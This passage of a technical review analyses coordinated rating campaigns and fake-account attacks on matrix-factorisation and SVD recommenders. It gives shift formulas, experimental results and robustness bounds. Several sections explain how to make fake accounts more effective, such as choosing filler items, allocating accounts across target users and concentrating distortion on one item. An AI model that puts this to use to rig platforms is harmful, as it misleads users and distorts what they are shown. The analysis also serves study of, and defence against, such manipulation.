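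Third, the group's members share one vector. When they don't, each member needs a separate weight. The general version of Shams and Leith's formula contains these weights in the form K = (I + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹(y − Xᵀv). Multiplying both sides by I + XᵀA⁻¹X and rearranging gives K = y − Xᵀv̂, so each member's weight is simply the residual that remains after the fit. For a mixed group, then,

change in the average = Σ (r_k − x_k·v̂) ū·A⁻¹x_k,

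where the sum runs over the members.

A mixed group can raise the average predicted relevance even when a uniform group does not. Suppose two members, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both rate the item +2. Their effects in the second dimension cancel, so the item's vector shifts by (0.52, 0). The average for outsiders with ū = (1, −0.5) rises by 0.52, whereas three identical members at (0.6, 0.8) lowered it by 0.66.

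The formula also shows how a member's high rating can weaken the others' effect. Suppose a fourth fan, at (0, 1.5), joins the original three and also gives +2. The model predicted 0 for this fan before the campaign, so the initial residual is positive. But the other three ratings alone move the item so far in the second dimension that the model would predict 2.85 for this fan. The fan's rating of 2 is lower than that, so adding it moves the item partway back, and the item's score for outsiders at (0, 1) drops from 1.90 to 1.63.

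The fourth premise is that the average covers only outsiders. Suppose there are eight outsiders, four at (1, 0) and four at (0, −1), and ten group members who were already on the platform. The outsiders' scores fall by 1.04 on average, but each member's score rises by 2.17, so the mean over all 18 people would rise by 0.75.

Finally, the formula assumes that the platform fits the item completely and uses a constant penalty. If the penalty grows with the number of ratings, average predicted relevance can change even when the residual is zero.

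### How far a campaign spread between clusters

It is easy to construct artificial user vectors for which moving an item's vector lowers its predicted relevance to some users. In the simplest example from Shams and Leith, one set of users is at (1, −1) and the other at (−1, 1). Moving an item from (0, 1) to (1, 0) raises its predicted relevance from −1 to 1 for the first set and lowers it from 1 to −1 for the second. Shams and Leith doubted that real tastes are so directly opposed, and they used film and book ratings to measure how much of a targeted campaign's effect extends to other users.

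The experiments used MovieLens ratings from 943 people and a dense part of the Goodreads book ratings, covering the 1,000 most active users and 1,682 of the books those users rated most. Each generated user followed the rating pattern of one of four clusters, which normally had 250 users each. The 100 fake accounts rated the target and items that the targeted cluster reliably liked more than other clusters did. At least 90 per cent of these accounts ended up in that cluster. The results are averages over 50 generated datasets.

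Shams and Leith plotted the gains relative to the remaining distance to five stars. Multiplying their published cluster vectors by the published shifts gives approximate gains in stars.

| Genuine ratings of the target | Dataset | Targeted cluster | Other three clusters | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all from the targeted cluster | MovieLens | +2.2 | +1.4, +1.4, +1.5 | +1.6 |
| | Goodreads | +2.3 | +1.5, +1.2, +1.2 | +1.5 |
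| 15, five from each other cluster | MovieLens | +2.7 | +0.2, +0.2, +0.1 | +0.8 |
| | Goodreads | +2.6 | +0.3, +0.1, +0.2 | +0.8 |

In the first version, the other clusters gained 50 to 70 per cent as much as the targeted one, though the fake accounts were not designed to resemble them. In the second, they gained at most about a tenth as much. When each of the other clusters supplied 250 genuine ratings instead of five, their gains were within 0.04 stars of zero, because genuine ratings limit how far predictions shift for the people who gave them and for similar users.

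The MovieLens vectors explain the difference. The fifth number is large and positive in all four clusters' vectors, between 0.63 and 0.88, so increasing the film's fifth number raises its predicted relevance for every cluster. That number rose by 1.03 in the first version but only 0.23 in the second, where ratings from the other clusters limited the increase. Most of the change in the second version was in the film's second number, which rose by 2.45. The second number is 0.61 in the targeted cluster's vector and between −0.16 and 0.06 in the others.

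No cluster's rating for the target item fell in any of these cases. Shams and Leith attributed this to their choice of target items, all of which had mean ratings of 3 or less, and suggested that a larger set of items or other datasets might include one for which another cluster's rating falls.

More items would probably not have helped. In their analysis, every rater's vector is at the centre of a cluster. Let G be the four-by-four table of inner products between the cluster vectors, and let N be the diagonal matrix of the number of genuine ratings the item has from each cluster. The same matrix identity that gives the shift for a mixed group shows that the alignments between all pairs of clusters form the table

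(λG⁻¹ + N)⁻¹.

If no off-diagonal entry of G⁻¹ is positive, a standard theorem about such matrices (called M-matrices) guarantees that this table has no negative entries, whatever N is. The published vectors meet this condition for both datasets. So when the residual is positive, a campaign that imitates any one of these clusters cannot lower the item's score in another, regardless of how many genuine ratings the item has or which clusters they came from. A loss could occur only with different clusters, or with raters scattered far enough from their cluster's centre.

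The condition on G⁻¹ means, roughly, that any two clusters still resemble each other after removing what they share with the remaining clusters. Positive inner products between all the vectors are not enough. In the running example, the existing raters, the group and the average outsider at (1, −0.5) all have positive inner products, yet average predicted relevance falls. This is because the group resembles that outsider only in the dimension the existing raters have already fixed, and differs in the dimension those raters left free.

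### Why real users have something in common

Shams and Leith explain the spread by the signs of the numbers in the cluster vectors. Seven of the ten numbers have the same sign in all four MovieLens clusters, and six of the ten do across the Goodreads clusters. Counting signs is a crude measure, because rotating all the user and item vectors together can change the count without changing any score. The angles between the cluster vectors don't change under rotation, and in both datasets they lie between about 43 and 56 degrees. The vectors therefore differ considerably but all point in broadly the same direction.

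Part of this agreement comes from the rating scale. Shams and Leith fitted raw ratings from 1 to 5, without subtracting an average or adding biases, so every user's vector has to give mostly positive scores to mostly the same items. Subtracting the overall average would remove much of this agreement, but many systems then add an item bias, which again gives all users a shared dimension.

Click data also produce a shared direction, because some items are popular with almost everyone. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) proves a lower bound on how closely the strongest pattern in a model's scores (the leading singular vector) follows the items' popularity. If popularity is inversely proportional to the cube of an item's rank (an exponent of 3), the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector of item popularities is at least 0.89. The proof requires an exponent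 above 2, which is a severe assumption because it means the second most popular item has less than a quarter as many interactions as the first.

Measurements on a trained model suggest that the pattern holds under milder conditions. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew a line from the centre of the least popular items' vectors to the centre of the most popular items' vectors. In a graph-based recommender trained with BPR on a million MovieLens ratings, an item's position along this line correlated at 0.99 with its popularity.

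Liu and colleagues argue that this line is close to the direction of the mean user vector, ū. They reason that each interaction pulls an item towards the user involved, and that a popular item's users are varied enough for their mean to be close to ū, whereas a niche item's users have a mean that points in a more specific direction. The argument leaves out the pushes away from users who chose something else. Cheng points out that in softmax models these pushes and pulls cancel on average once training has converged. Still, the argument gives a useful rule for the early steps of a campaign. If the group is a cross-section of the platform, its mean vector is close to ū, so the dot product of that vector with ū is close to ū·ū, which cannot be negative. If the group has unusual tastes, the dot product may be negative.

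In least squares on clicks, missing entries dominate A for an ordinary item, so A is close to a multiple of Σ uuᵀ over all users. Apart from the penalty, A⁻¹ū then points in the same direction as the vector of an imaginary item that every user has chosen. Since ū·A⁻¹x equals x·A⁻¹ū, a group with a positive residual raises the average exactly when the model would give the imaginary item a positive score for that group. The group would fail to raise the average only if the model places its tastes opposite the mainstream.

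If the model also has unpenalised item biases, even that exception disappears. Every user's vector then includes a constant 1, so an item vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere scores exactly 1 for everybody, including the group. As in ordinary regression with an intercept, the mean prediction matches the mean of the data, so changing some of an item's zeros to ones raises its mean prediction. This applies to items with few existing choosers, whose own contribution to A is small.

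In a softmax model, extra popularity need not raise an item's score for everyone. Cheng shows that the ideal score of an item for a user is the sum of three terms: the logarithm of the item's overall share of interactions, a measure of how much more often this user chooses it than people in general do, and a constant for that user. If a campaign doubles the item's share, the first term rises by 0.69 for everybody. But users outside the campaign choose the item as often as before, so their rate relative to people in general halves, and the second term falls by 0.69. A model with enough freedom to fit each user separately would leave these users' scores unchanged. Any spread to them therefore comes from the model having to describe many users with a few shared numbers.

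A platform can also reduce the shared component deliberately. Cheng trained a model on shopping logs from Alibaba with the popularity term kept outside the inner product, and the part of the scores aligned with popularity shrank by 98.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the user vectors after training, moving them away from the popularity direction and towards each user's favourite items. With matrix factorisation on data from the shopping site Tmall, the average number of interactions per item in users' top ten fell from 1,473 to 967, and accuracy improved. Both changes weaken what outsiders have in common with the group, so more of a campaign's effect would probably stay among people with similar tastes, though neither study tested a coordinated campaign.

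### Reaching some users and not others

A group that wants to influence only part of the audience has trouble confining the effect to those people. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Spattack*, studied this in federated recommenders, where user vectors stay on people's devices and the devices send only proposed changes to the shared model. They chose a few items at random and treated the people who had interacted with all of them as the intended audience. In both MovieLens and data from the games store Steam, as the share of malicious devices grew, existing attacks got the target item shown to more of the intended audience, but also to more of everyone else.

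To limit the spread, Yan and colleagues had the malicious devices imitate users inside and outside the intended audience, promoting the item to the imitated audience members and demoting it to the imitated outsiders. This reached the intended audience with little effect on others, even when only 0.1 per cent of users were malicious. Devices that submit arbitrary changes have more power than accounts that submit ratings, but the same principle applies when the shifts from a mixed group of accounts are added together. Low ratings from accounts that resemble the other users can cancel the unwanted part of the total shift.

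An item's average predicted relevance is also easier to raise for an audience with similar tastes. For any chosen audience, ū becomes the mean of its users' vectors. If their tastes vary widely, the vectors partly cancel and the mean is short. In the extreme case of two users at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the mean is zero and no shift can raise the item's predicted relevance for both. *IndirectAD* (2025), which promotes a target with the help of a second item that the audience already likes, had a larger advantage over plain injection when the audience shared tastes than when it was chosen at random. The paper's explanation is that a random audience may have no single item that appeals to everyone in it.

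Among users with similar tastes, a user's gain is proportional to the length of their vector, so someone at (0, 2) gains twice as much as someone at (0, 1). *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) found that attacks more often got a target into the top 50 for users whose past behaviour the model fitted well. Vector length could be part of the reason, since the penalty keeps vectors short for users with few or inconsistent interactions, who are also hard to fit. If so, a campaign affects these users least.

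## How the group's histories and the item's genuine ratings set the size of the shift

The calculations so far have taken the group's vector x and the item's information matrix A as given. The vector x depends on everything a group member has rated, and A depends on everyone who has rated the item. The group has some control over x but almost none over who has already rated the item.

### Accounts that rate only the target

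In the half of alternating least squares that holds the item vectors fixed, the algorithm computes each user's vector from the items that user rated. Shams and Leith give the update, which mirrors the one for items:

x = (Σ v_j v_jᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ r_j v_j,

where both sums run over the rated items. If a new account rates only the target, each sum has a single term. Because (v vᵀ + λI) v = (‖v‖² + λ) v, the solution is

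x = r v / (‖v‖² + λ).

So the account's vector is parallel to the target's current vector. The model's score for the account is r‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + λ), which leaves a residual of λr/(‖v‖² + λ). Putting both into the formula for the shift gives

v̂ − v = [m λ r² / ((‖v‖² + λ)² (1 + ms))] A⁻¹v.

Everything in the square brackets is positive, so the item moves along A⁻¹v. This direction always makes an acute angle with v, and it is the same as v if the existing raters share one vector. The accounts therefore mainly lengthen the item's vector. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction multiplies every outsider's score by the same factor, so scores rise for users who were predicted to like the item and fall for those who were predicted to dislike it.

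The rating appears only as r², including within s, so on a scale centred on zero, ratings of +2 and −2 have the same effect on the item. This happens because the model has no other evidence about the account's tastes. The fit gives the account tastes that match the item's vector after a +2 and opposite tastes after a −2, so both ratings are consistent with the vector the item already had.

In the running example, the item starts at (−0.8, 0) because four users with the vector (1, 0) rated it −1. Three new accounts that rate only this item, each giving it +2, get the vector (−0.98, 0), and the item moves to (−1.25, 0). Its predicted score for the four users who disliked it falls from −0.80 to −1.25, even though it received three top ratings.

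Two features of real systems change this. If the model has item biases, a high rating normally raises the item's bias, which raises its score for every user. If missing clicks count as weak zeros, an account with one click also has a zero for every other item. The account's vector is then parallel to (α₀ Σ v_j v_jᵀ + λI)⁻¹v, where the sum is over all items. This turns the vector away from the directions that many items share.

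### What filler interactions add

Filler interactions give the model separate evidence about an account. Suppose each of the three accounts also rates some films +1, and those films have vectors (1, 0) or (0, 1). With λ = 1, one round of updates produces these results.

| Ratings by each account | Account's vector | Item's new vector | Item's score at (1, 0) | Item's score at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
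| Target only | (−0.98, 0) | (−1.25, 0) | −1.25 | 0 |
| Target and five films at (0, 1) | (−0.98, 0.83) | (−1.00, 0.83) | −1.00 | 0.83 |
| Target and five films at each | (0.51, 0.83) | (−0.57, 1.86) | −0.57 | 1.86 |

With ten fillers, the accounts' vectors end up close to (0.6, 0.8), the group's vector in earlier calculations, and the item's scores rise for both kinds of outsider.

Fillers also preserve the residual. Let x₀ be the vector an account would get from its fillers alone, and let B be the sum of v_j v_jᵀ over the fillers plus λI. By the same algebra as for items, adding the target's rating changes the account's vector to

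x = x₀ + [(r − x₀·v) / (1 + v·B⁻¹v)] B⁻¹v,

and the residual shrinks from r − x₀·v to (r − x₀·v)/(1 + v·B⁻¹v). When the account has few other ratings, B is small and the model can fit the surprising rating by adjusting the account's vector. When it has many, the account's vector hardly moves, so more of the adjustment has to come from the item. In the table, the remaining residual is 1.22 for the accounts with no fillers and 2.41 for those with ten.

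Shams and Leith chose filler items that the targeted cluster reliably liked more than other clusters did. Random fillers could have placed a fake account in the wrong cluster, and too few might not have placed it reliably in any cluster. Each fake account rated as many fillers as the least active genuine user had rated items, and gave ratings close to the targeted cluster's mean. Choosing and rating fillers this way requires knowing each cluster's mean rating for every item, which Shams and Leith consider realistic because sites such as Amazon and Goodreads display users' ratings publicly.

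The fake accounts' vectors can also affect recommendations directly if a platform gives everyone in a cluster the same recommendations based on the cluster's mean vector. Shams and Leith tested this by updating only the user vectors. Even with twice as many fake accounts as genuine users in the cluster, the target's predicted rating rose by less than 30 per cent of the gap to five stars, so moving the cluster's mean is a much weaker method than moving the item's vector. It also changed the cluster's predicted ratings for other items, with larger changes for items whose vectors resembled the target's.

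### Counting paths between a user and an item

An attacker usually can't see a platform's vectors, so they need another way to judge how close an account is to the people it is meant to influence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, treat the data as a network that links each user to every item they liked. A three-step path goes from a user to an item they liked, then to another user who liked it, then to the target item.

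The number of paths is the sum, over everyone who liked the target, of the items that person has in common with the user. If a fake account likes the target and four films that the user also liked, it adds four paths. If it likes only the target, it adds none for anybody who hasn't already liked the target. This matches the vector result that accounts without fillers cannot bring the item closer to a new audience.

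According to Proposition 1 in the paper, when a user has no recorded interaction with an item, the model's score for the pair is positively correlated with the number of three-step paths between them. The main proof is for matrix factorisation trained with BPR and relies on three assumptions.

- After training, each user's vector is a constant times the sum of the vectors of the items they liked, minus a correction for the average item. Each item's vector has the same form, with users in place of items. Wang and colleagues derive this from the BPR updates by assuming that the weight g is about equal for all triples.
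- The model fits its training data so well that every recorded pair has about the same high score, and every other pair has a score close to zero.
- The data are sparse. The cube of the average number of interactions per user or item is far smaller than the number of items.

Under the first assumption, the score u·v expands into a sum over all pairs of one item the user liked and one person who liked the target. Under the second, a pair counts only if that person liked that item, which completes one three-step path from the user to the target. The third allows the proof to drop the corrections, so the score is roughly a constant times the number of paths.

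The sparsity assumption is badly wrong for one of the paper's datasets, MovieLens-1M, which has a million ratings of about 4,000 films by about 6,000 people. Even if only half of the ratings count as likes, the average user or film has about 100, and the cube of 100 is a million, which is 250 times the number of films. The proof therefore makes the correlation plausible but doesn't establish it for data like these.

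To measure the correlation, Wang and colleagues ranked all the unrecorded pairs by number of paths, divided them into 50 groups, and compared the groups' average path counts with their average scores. The rank correlation was at least 0.998 for matrix factorisation and two neural models. Averages over such large groups hide nearly all the variation between individual pairs, so the correlation across individual pairs could be much weaker. Popular items also have both many paths and high scores, which would by itself produce much of the correlation.

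A more practical test gives better support. Wang and colleagues divided 100 fake accounts among an intended audience, typically of 50 people, using path counts to decide how many accounts should imitate each person. When they combined this allocation with one existing method of generating profiles, a popular MovieLens film reached the top ten of 2.1 per cent of all users. The figure was 1.5 per cent both when the method imitated the intended audience without regard to how hard each person was to influence and when simulated attacks on a substitute model set the allocation. Counting paths took about a minute, compared with about an hour for each simulation.

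A new account can add paths but never remove any, so counting paths always predicts that a campaign will help or do nothing. It cannot predict the falls in relevance that least squares produces when the group and an outsider differ in the dimension that the existing raters left unconstrained. The proof drops several corrections, including the negative terms, which arise because BPR pushes an item's vector away from users who chose something else.

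### Members with histories of their own

A genuine member's past ratings act as a long list of filler ratings, except that nobody chose them for the campaign. In MovieLens 100K, the 943-person dataset that Shams and Leith also used, the average person has rated 106 films. One more rating barely changes such a person's vector, so an organiser can influence the group's vectors only by choosing whom to recruit.

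Karan and colleagues used this dataset to simulate campaigns by groups of 10, 20 and 50 existing users. They sorted the users into ten clusters by taste, then drew between 10 and 100 per cent of each group from one cluster and any remaining members from the others. At 10 per cent, the group was mixed. The targets were the ten films that the members collectively rated highest. All the members changed their ratings of these films to five stars to promote them, or to one star to demote them. Karan and colleagues ran each combination 100 times and compared how often the targets appeared in top-ten lists before and after the changes.

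Group size mattered most, followed by the similarity of the group's members, which mattered much less. Similarity made almost no difference when groups tried to promote an item, but when they tried to demote one, groups drawn entirely from one cluster tended to do worse than more mixed groups.

Demotion was also easier than promotion. Karan and colleagues suggest that this is because a film can drop out of a top ten more easily than it can enter one, given how many films compete for the places. The choice of targets probably contributed as well. When a member changes an existing rating, A stays the same, because the member was already one of the item's raters. Only the right-hand side of the least-squares equation changes, and with the user vectors fixed the shift is

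v̂ − v = m (r_new − r_old) A⁻¹x.

The old rating replaces the model's predicted score. Someone who gave a film four stars can add only one star by promoting it but can remove three by demoting it, and someone who gave it five can add nothing. Since the targets were the group's favourites, most members could add little by promoting them. The demotion results also come from an unusual kind of campaign, in which people demote the films they like best.

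The formula helps to explain the importance of size too. When members change existing ratings, the shift is proportional to the number who take part, whereas the effect of new ratings levels off. (The experiment used gradient descent and refitted the user vectors, so the formula is only a guide to it.)

Similarity may have mattered so little because it has two opposing effects. Similar members all push the item in one direction, but a mixed group's mean vector is closer to the average outsider's, and the experiment counted recommendations to users in general. The design can't separate these effects from each other or from the choice of films, because groups with different members also had different favourites and therefore different targets.

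Karan and colleagues then had two groups act at once. Each group had its own list of targets, and the groups' main clusters were as far apart as possible. Two promoting groups helped each other, as did two demoting groups. When one group promoted and the other demoted, each made the other less effective.

If places in the top ten were the main constraint, the reverse would happen, because two promoting groups would get in each other's way and a demoting group would free up places for a promoting one. One half-round of least squares wouldn't produce this pattern for separate targets either, since it calculates each item's vector separately. The two lists may have partly overlapped, because a film that almost everyone likes could be a favourite of both groups. Or the campaigns may have affected each other through the refitted user vectors. Either could produce the pattern, and the experiment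 doesn't show which did.

In a separate test, the paper looked at groups trying to influence a language model that classified CVs, and found that success dropped by up to 75 per cent when a second group acted. This figure should not be applied to recommenders.

### Which genuine ratings protect an item

The item's existing raters resist the group through A. In Theorem 2, Shams and Leith ask what happens to A⁻¹x, the direction and scale of the shift, as an item collects N more genuine ratings. If they all come from users at x, the Sherman–Morrison identity gives

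new A⁻¹x = A⁻¹x / (1 + Ns),

which approaches zero as N grows. With enough ratings from people like those the group is targeting, the item can hardly move. If the ratings instead come from another cluster, with vector g, the limit is

A⁻¹x − [(g·A⁻¹x) / (g·A⁻¹g)] A⁻¹g.

This is zero only if g is parallel to x. Otherwise, some of the shift remains no matter how many ratings the other cluster supplies. Shams and Leith conclude that only ratings from the targeted cluster guarantee protection.

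The next table shows the size of the difference in the running example. In each row, all the existing raters gave the item −1, and three group members at (0.6, 0.8) then give it +2.

| Existing raters | Shift in the item's vector | Members needed to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 at (1, 0) | (0.28, 1.90) | 1.4 |
| 40 at (1, 0) | (0.04, 2.11) | 1.5 |
| 20 at (1, 0) and 20 at (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.33) | 21 |
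| 40 at (0.6, 0.8) | (0.12, 0.16) | 41 |

If forty raters of the same kind replace the four, the item hardly moves along (1, 0) but moves slightly further along (0, 1). The thirty-six extra ratings contain no information about the second dimension, but they bring the item closer to (−1, 0), which makes the group's residual slightly larger.

The third row shows that the theorem's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. None of those forty raters shares the group's vector, but together they protect the item well because that vector is a combination of theirs. The proof considers only one other cluster at a time. In general, A⁻¹x approaches zero as ratings accumulate from any set of users whose vectors can be combined to make x. The three other clusters in Shams and Leith's experiments could not do this, since three vectors cover at most three of the ten dimensions. Real raters are more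 scattered than cluster centres, so a film with a large and varied audience should be better protected than the theorem suggests.

Shams and Leith tested the theorem with 100 fake accounts and different numbers of genuine ratings. These are the targeted cluster's approximate gains in stars, calculated as before:

| Genuine ratings of the target | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from the targeted cluster | +2.2 | +2.3 |
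| 250 from the targeted cluster | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 from each of the other three clusters | +2.7 | +2.6 |
| 250 from each of the other three clusters | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Adding 245 ratings from the targeted cluster removed about three-quarters of the gain. Adding 735 from the other clusters removed less than a tenth.

The results also fit the formula for the shift well. If the genuine raters and the fake accounts share one vector and the penalty is small, 100 accounts should close 100/(N + 100) of the gap to five stars, where N is the number of genuine ratings. For 5, 50, 100, 175 and 250 genuine ratings, that is 95, 67, 50, 36 and 29 per cent. Shams and Leith report that the accounts closed at least half the gap in the first three cases and less than 40 per cent in the last two. On the larger MovieLens-1M dataset, the share fell from about 90 to about 30 per cent over the same range. The pattern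 also held when they refitted the user and item vectors together.

When Shams and Leith increased the number of people in the targeted cluster from 250 to 1,000 but kept the film's genuine ratings at five, the fake accounts were as effective as before. With star ratings, a film with few genuine ratings is as exposed to fake accounts on a huge platform as on a small one. This doesn't hold for click data, because the people who ignored an item count as weak zeros in A.

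### A limit on average distortion

Some recommenders have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the item's ratings. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) studied methods that predict a probability for each possible rating. They call a method linear if the distribution it learns from two combined datasets is the average of the distributions it would learn from each, weighted by the number of accounts in each dataset. "Linear" here refers to this averaging of distributions, not to inner products.

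Suppose a fraction f of the accounts are fake, and the person receiving predictions has rated t products. Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the predictions made with and without the fake accounts. They prove that for any linear method, the average distortion over the t products satisfies

distortion ≤ (1/t) ln[1/(1 − f)].

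Let P be the distribution learned from honest accounts and Q the one learned from fake accounts. The method uses the mixture (1 − f)P + fQ, which gives any set of ratings at least (1 − f) times the probability that P gives it. The logarithm of P's probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most ln[1/(1 − f)], however many ratings the set contains. The expected value of that logarithm is the total distortion over all t products, so the average distortion per product is at most ln[1/(1 − f)]/t.

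A person's own ratings gradually show whether that person resembles the honest accounts or the fake ones, and the method gives less weight to the accounts that predicted those ratings badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in predicted ratings is at most √(ln[1/(1 − f)]/2t), where f is the fraction of accounts that are fake and t is the number of products the person has rated. This bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data. It falls below 0.05 after 22 ratings if a tenth of the accounts are fake, and after 139 if half are.

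Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a person's rating from the ratings of the most similar users, have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which all honest users agree that every odd-numbered product is good and every even-numbered one is bad, though each leaves some products unrated. Each honest user has a fake twin that copies that user's ratings and fills the gaps with wrong ones. However many products a new person rates, a third of their nearest neighbours are fake accounts that are wrong about the next odd-numbered product. The root-mean-square distortion stays at 0.24, while the bound for a linear method falls below that after seven ratings.

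They also ran an experiment on Netflix ratings. They treated 4,000 real users as honest and added between 444 and 4,000 fake accounts, which gave top ratings to half of the 500 films. One linear method and one that becomes approximately linear with enough data both stayed within the bound. For people with long rating histories, the nearest-neighbour method had much larger distortions than either of them. It also had the largest prediction errors without any manipulation, so the two more robust methods were also more accurate in this test.

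### Why one item can still move a long way

Yan and Van Roy say that their results don't protect any particular product. Their bound limits the total distortion, and a campaign can concentrate all of it on one item. If a tenth of the accounts are fake and a person has rated 100 products, the root-mean-square distortion is at most 0.023. But if 99 of the predictions are unaffected, the remaining one can be wrong by 0.23, almost a full star on a five-star scale. More ratings from this person would lower the average without lowering that maximum.

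The bound also averages over people. Suppose nine of 900 honest accounts share an unusual taste and dislike the target. A hundred fake accounts copy that taste exactly, except that they rate the target highly. When a tenth person with the same taste arrives, their history matches both groups equally well, so the fake accounts have 92 per cent of the weight in the prediction for the target. A longer history doesn't help, because the fake accounts match all of it. The average distortion stays small because few people have this taste and only one product is affected. If all 900 honest accounts had shared the taste, the fake accounts would have had 10 per cent of the weight. As in Shams and Leith's theorem, the target's protection depends on how many genuine accounts resemble the intended audience.

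Matrix factorisation on star ratings can exceed the single-product limit. When Shams and Leith's target film had five genuine ratings, all from the targeted cluster, adding 100 fake accounts to 1,000 genuine ones changed its MovieLens scores by a root mean square of about 1.7 stars across the four clusters. A linear method with the same share of fake accounts could not have changed them by more than about 0.9. In a linear method, all 1,000 genuine accounts keep their weight for every product, including products they never rated. The linear method that Yan and Van Roy tested, for example, treats a missing rating as evidence spread evenly over the scale. In least squares on star ratings, people who haven't rated the film contribute nothing to its A, so only five genuine raters offset the 100 fake accounts.

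## When a niche item's signal survives low-rank approximation

The earlier formulas describe how an item's vector moves within a fixed set of dimensions. A recommender also has to learn its dimensions, and a taste that few people share may not get one. People with that taste can end up with user vectors of zero. The sign condition for a fixed set of dimensions then doesn't help them, because their inner product with the item's vector stays zero however that vector moves. The item's predicted relevance to them can rise only if the dimensions change, which a coordinated group can sometimes cause.

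### Components and singular values

Singular value decomposition splits a table of numbers into a sum of components. Each component assigns one number to every user and one to every item. Its entry for a user and an item is the product of their two numbers and the component's weight, called a singular value. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the table's squared entries, so a component with a large singular value accounts for a large part of the table.

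Suppose 25 users each give the same item a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, and no one else rates that item. These ratings form one component with a singular value of √25 = 5. If only four users rate the item this way, the singular value is √4 = 2.

Truncated singular value decomposition keeps the k components with the largest singular values and drops the rest. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) states for recommenders, shows that no other table built from k components has a smaller total squared error. Each remaining component supplies one dimension of the user and item vectors. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that the method was a core part of leading entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, and says it remains a robust baseline.

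Matrix factorisation with a regularisation penalty makes a similar cut. If the table has no empty cells and the vectors have enough dimensions, the best solution with penalty weight λ subtracts λ from each singular value above λ. It drops the other components, which removes weak tastes completely.

### Why minority tastes disappear

Fedorova and colleagues build their model on this cut. Their table has a rating for every user-item pair, where a rating can stand for any amount of interaction and 0 means no interest. Each user belongs to a majority or a minority, and each item is either popular or niche. Majority users rate every niche item 0, and minority users rate every popular item 0. The recommender keeps only the components with singular values above a threshold α. It then shows each user the single item with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the most popular item.

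Because the two groups have no items in common, the table consists of two separate blocks, and its singular values are those of the majority block and those of the minority block. Theorem 3.1 covers the case where α is above every singular value of the minority block and below every nonzero singular value of the majority block. The recommender then reproduces the majority's ratings exactly and replaces the minority's with zeros. Every majority user gets a favourite item. Minority users have a score of 0 for every item, so the tie-break gives them a popular item they have no interest in.

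A group counts as a minority here if its patterns are weak, which depends only partly on its size. A hundred users with a hundred different favourites produce a hundred components, each with a singular value of 1. With α = 3, the recommender would drop all of them but keep a taste that 25 users share.

### How much a group has to add

Now suppose m majority users agree to rate one niche item η instead of 0. The theorem requires that the item's genuine fans like nothing else. Besides α, η and m, the conditions use five quantities:

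- p is the number of popular items.
- σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the majority block.
- q is the sum of the squares of the genuine fans' ratings of the niche item.
- a measures how concentrated the group is. For each popular item, add up the group members' ratings of it. The largest of these totals is a.
- κ is the smallest of the majority users' top ratings, where a user's top rating is the one they give their favourite item.

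Theorem 3.2 and Corollary 3.1 show that, if α is above the minority block's largest singular value, the campaign succeeds whenever

0 < η < κ and α < √( min{σ², q + mη²} − ηa√p ).

If the coordination succeeds, the niche item's fans now get their favourite, and every majority user still gets one of theirs. The other minority users still get an item that doesn't interest them, so no one is worse off.

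The second condition comes from estimating the weakest component after the campaign. Once the group's ratings are included, the squared entries in the niche item's column sum to q + mη². If none of the item's raters had rated any popular items, it would have its own component with singular value √(q + mη²). But the group members also rate popular items, so the niche item's column partly resembles the popular columns, and existing components can describe that part. The term ηa√p is an upper limit on how much this overlap lowers the singular value. The condition takes a minimum because the weakest component might be a popular one, with singular value σ. If even the weakest component's singular value stays above α, the recommender reproduces the ratings of both the popular items and the niche item exactly.

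Together the conditions put η within a range. Its lower limit is

η > [a√p + √(pa² + 4m(α² − q))] / (2m),

since the group has to make up the difference between q and α² and also cover the loss from overlap. Doubling η adds as much to mη² as quadrupling the number of members, so strong ratings help more than extra members do.

η has two upper limits. It must stay below κ, because otherwise the niche item could overtake a member's own favourite, and the recommender would show that member something they don't like. It must also stay below (σ² − α²)/(a√p) so that the overlap doesn't pull a popular component below α.

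### Why the group should come from many audiences

In the following example, 16 popular items each get a rating of 1 from 25 users, and no user likes more than one item. Four other users rate a niche item 1, and α = 3. The popular items' components each have a singular value of 5, and the niche item's component has a singular value of 2, so without a campaign the recommender drops the niche item.

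One fan of each popular item now rates the niche item 0.8, so q + mη² = 4 + 16 × 0.64 = 14.24. Only one group member likes any given popular item, so a = 1 and the overlap term is 0.8 × 1 × √16 = 3.2. The bound is √(14.24 − 3.2) ≈ 3.32, which is above α, so the campaign works. The true smallest singular value is about 3.66.

The next table compares this group with some alternatives, all with 16 members. A dash means the number under the square root is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee.

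| Group | η | Guaranteed minimum | True smallest singular value | Niche component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fan of each popular item | 0.2 | 1.96 | 2.15 | dropped |
| One fan of each popular item | 0.6 | 2.71 | 3.06 | kept |
| One fan of each popular item | 0.8 | 3.32 | 3.66 | kept |
| Eight fans of each of two popular items | 0.8 | – | 3.02 | kept |
| Sixteen fans of one popular item | 0.8 | – | 2.39 | dropped |

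When all sixteen members come from one popular item's audience, most of the people who rate the niche item also like that popular item. The two columns then look so similar that a single component describes most of both. In this example, the weakest component stays above 3 exactly when

η² Σ (c − c²/16) > 5,

where the sum runs over the popular items and c is the number of members from each item's audience. One audience contributes most with eight members, when c − c²/16 is 4, and contributes nothing with sixteen. Since 4η² can't exceed 5 while η is below 1, no group from a single audience can get the niche component above the threshold, however many members it has.

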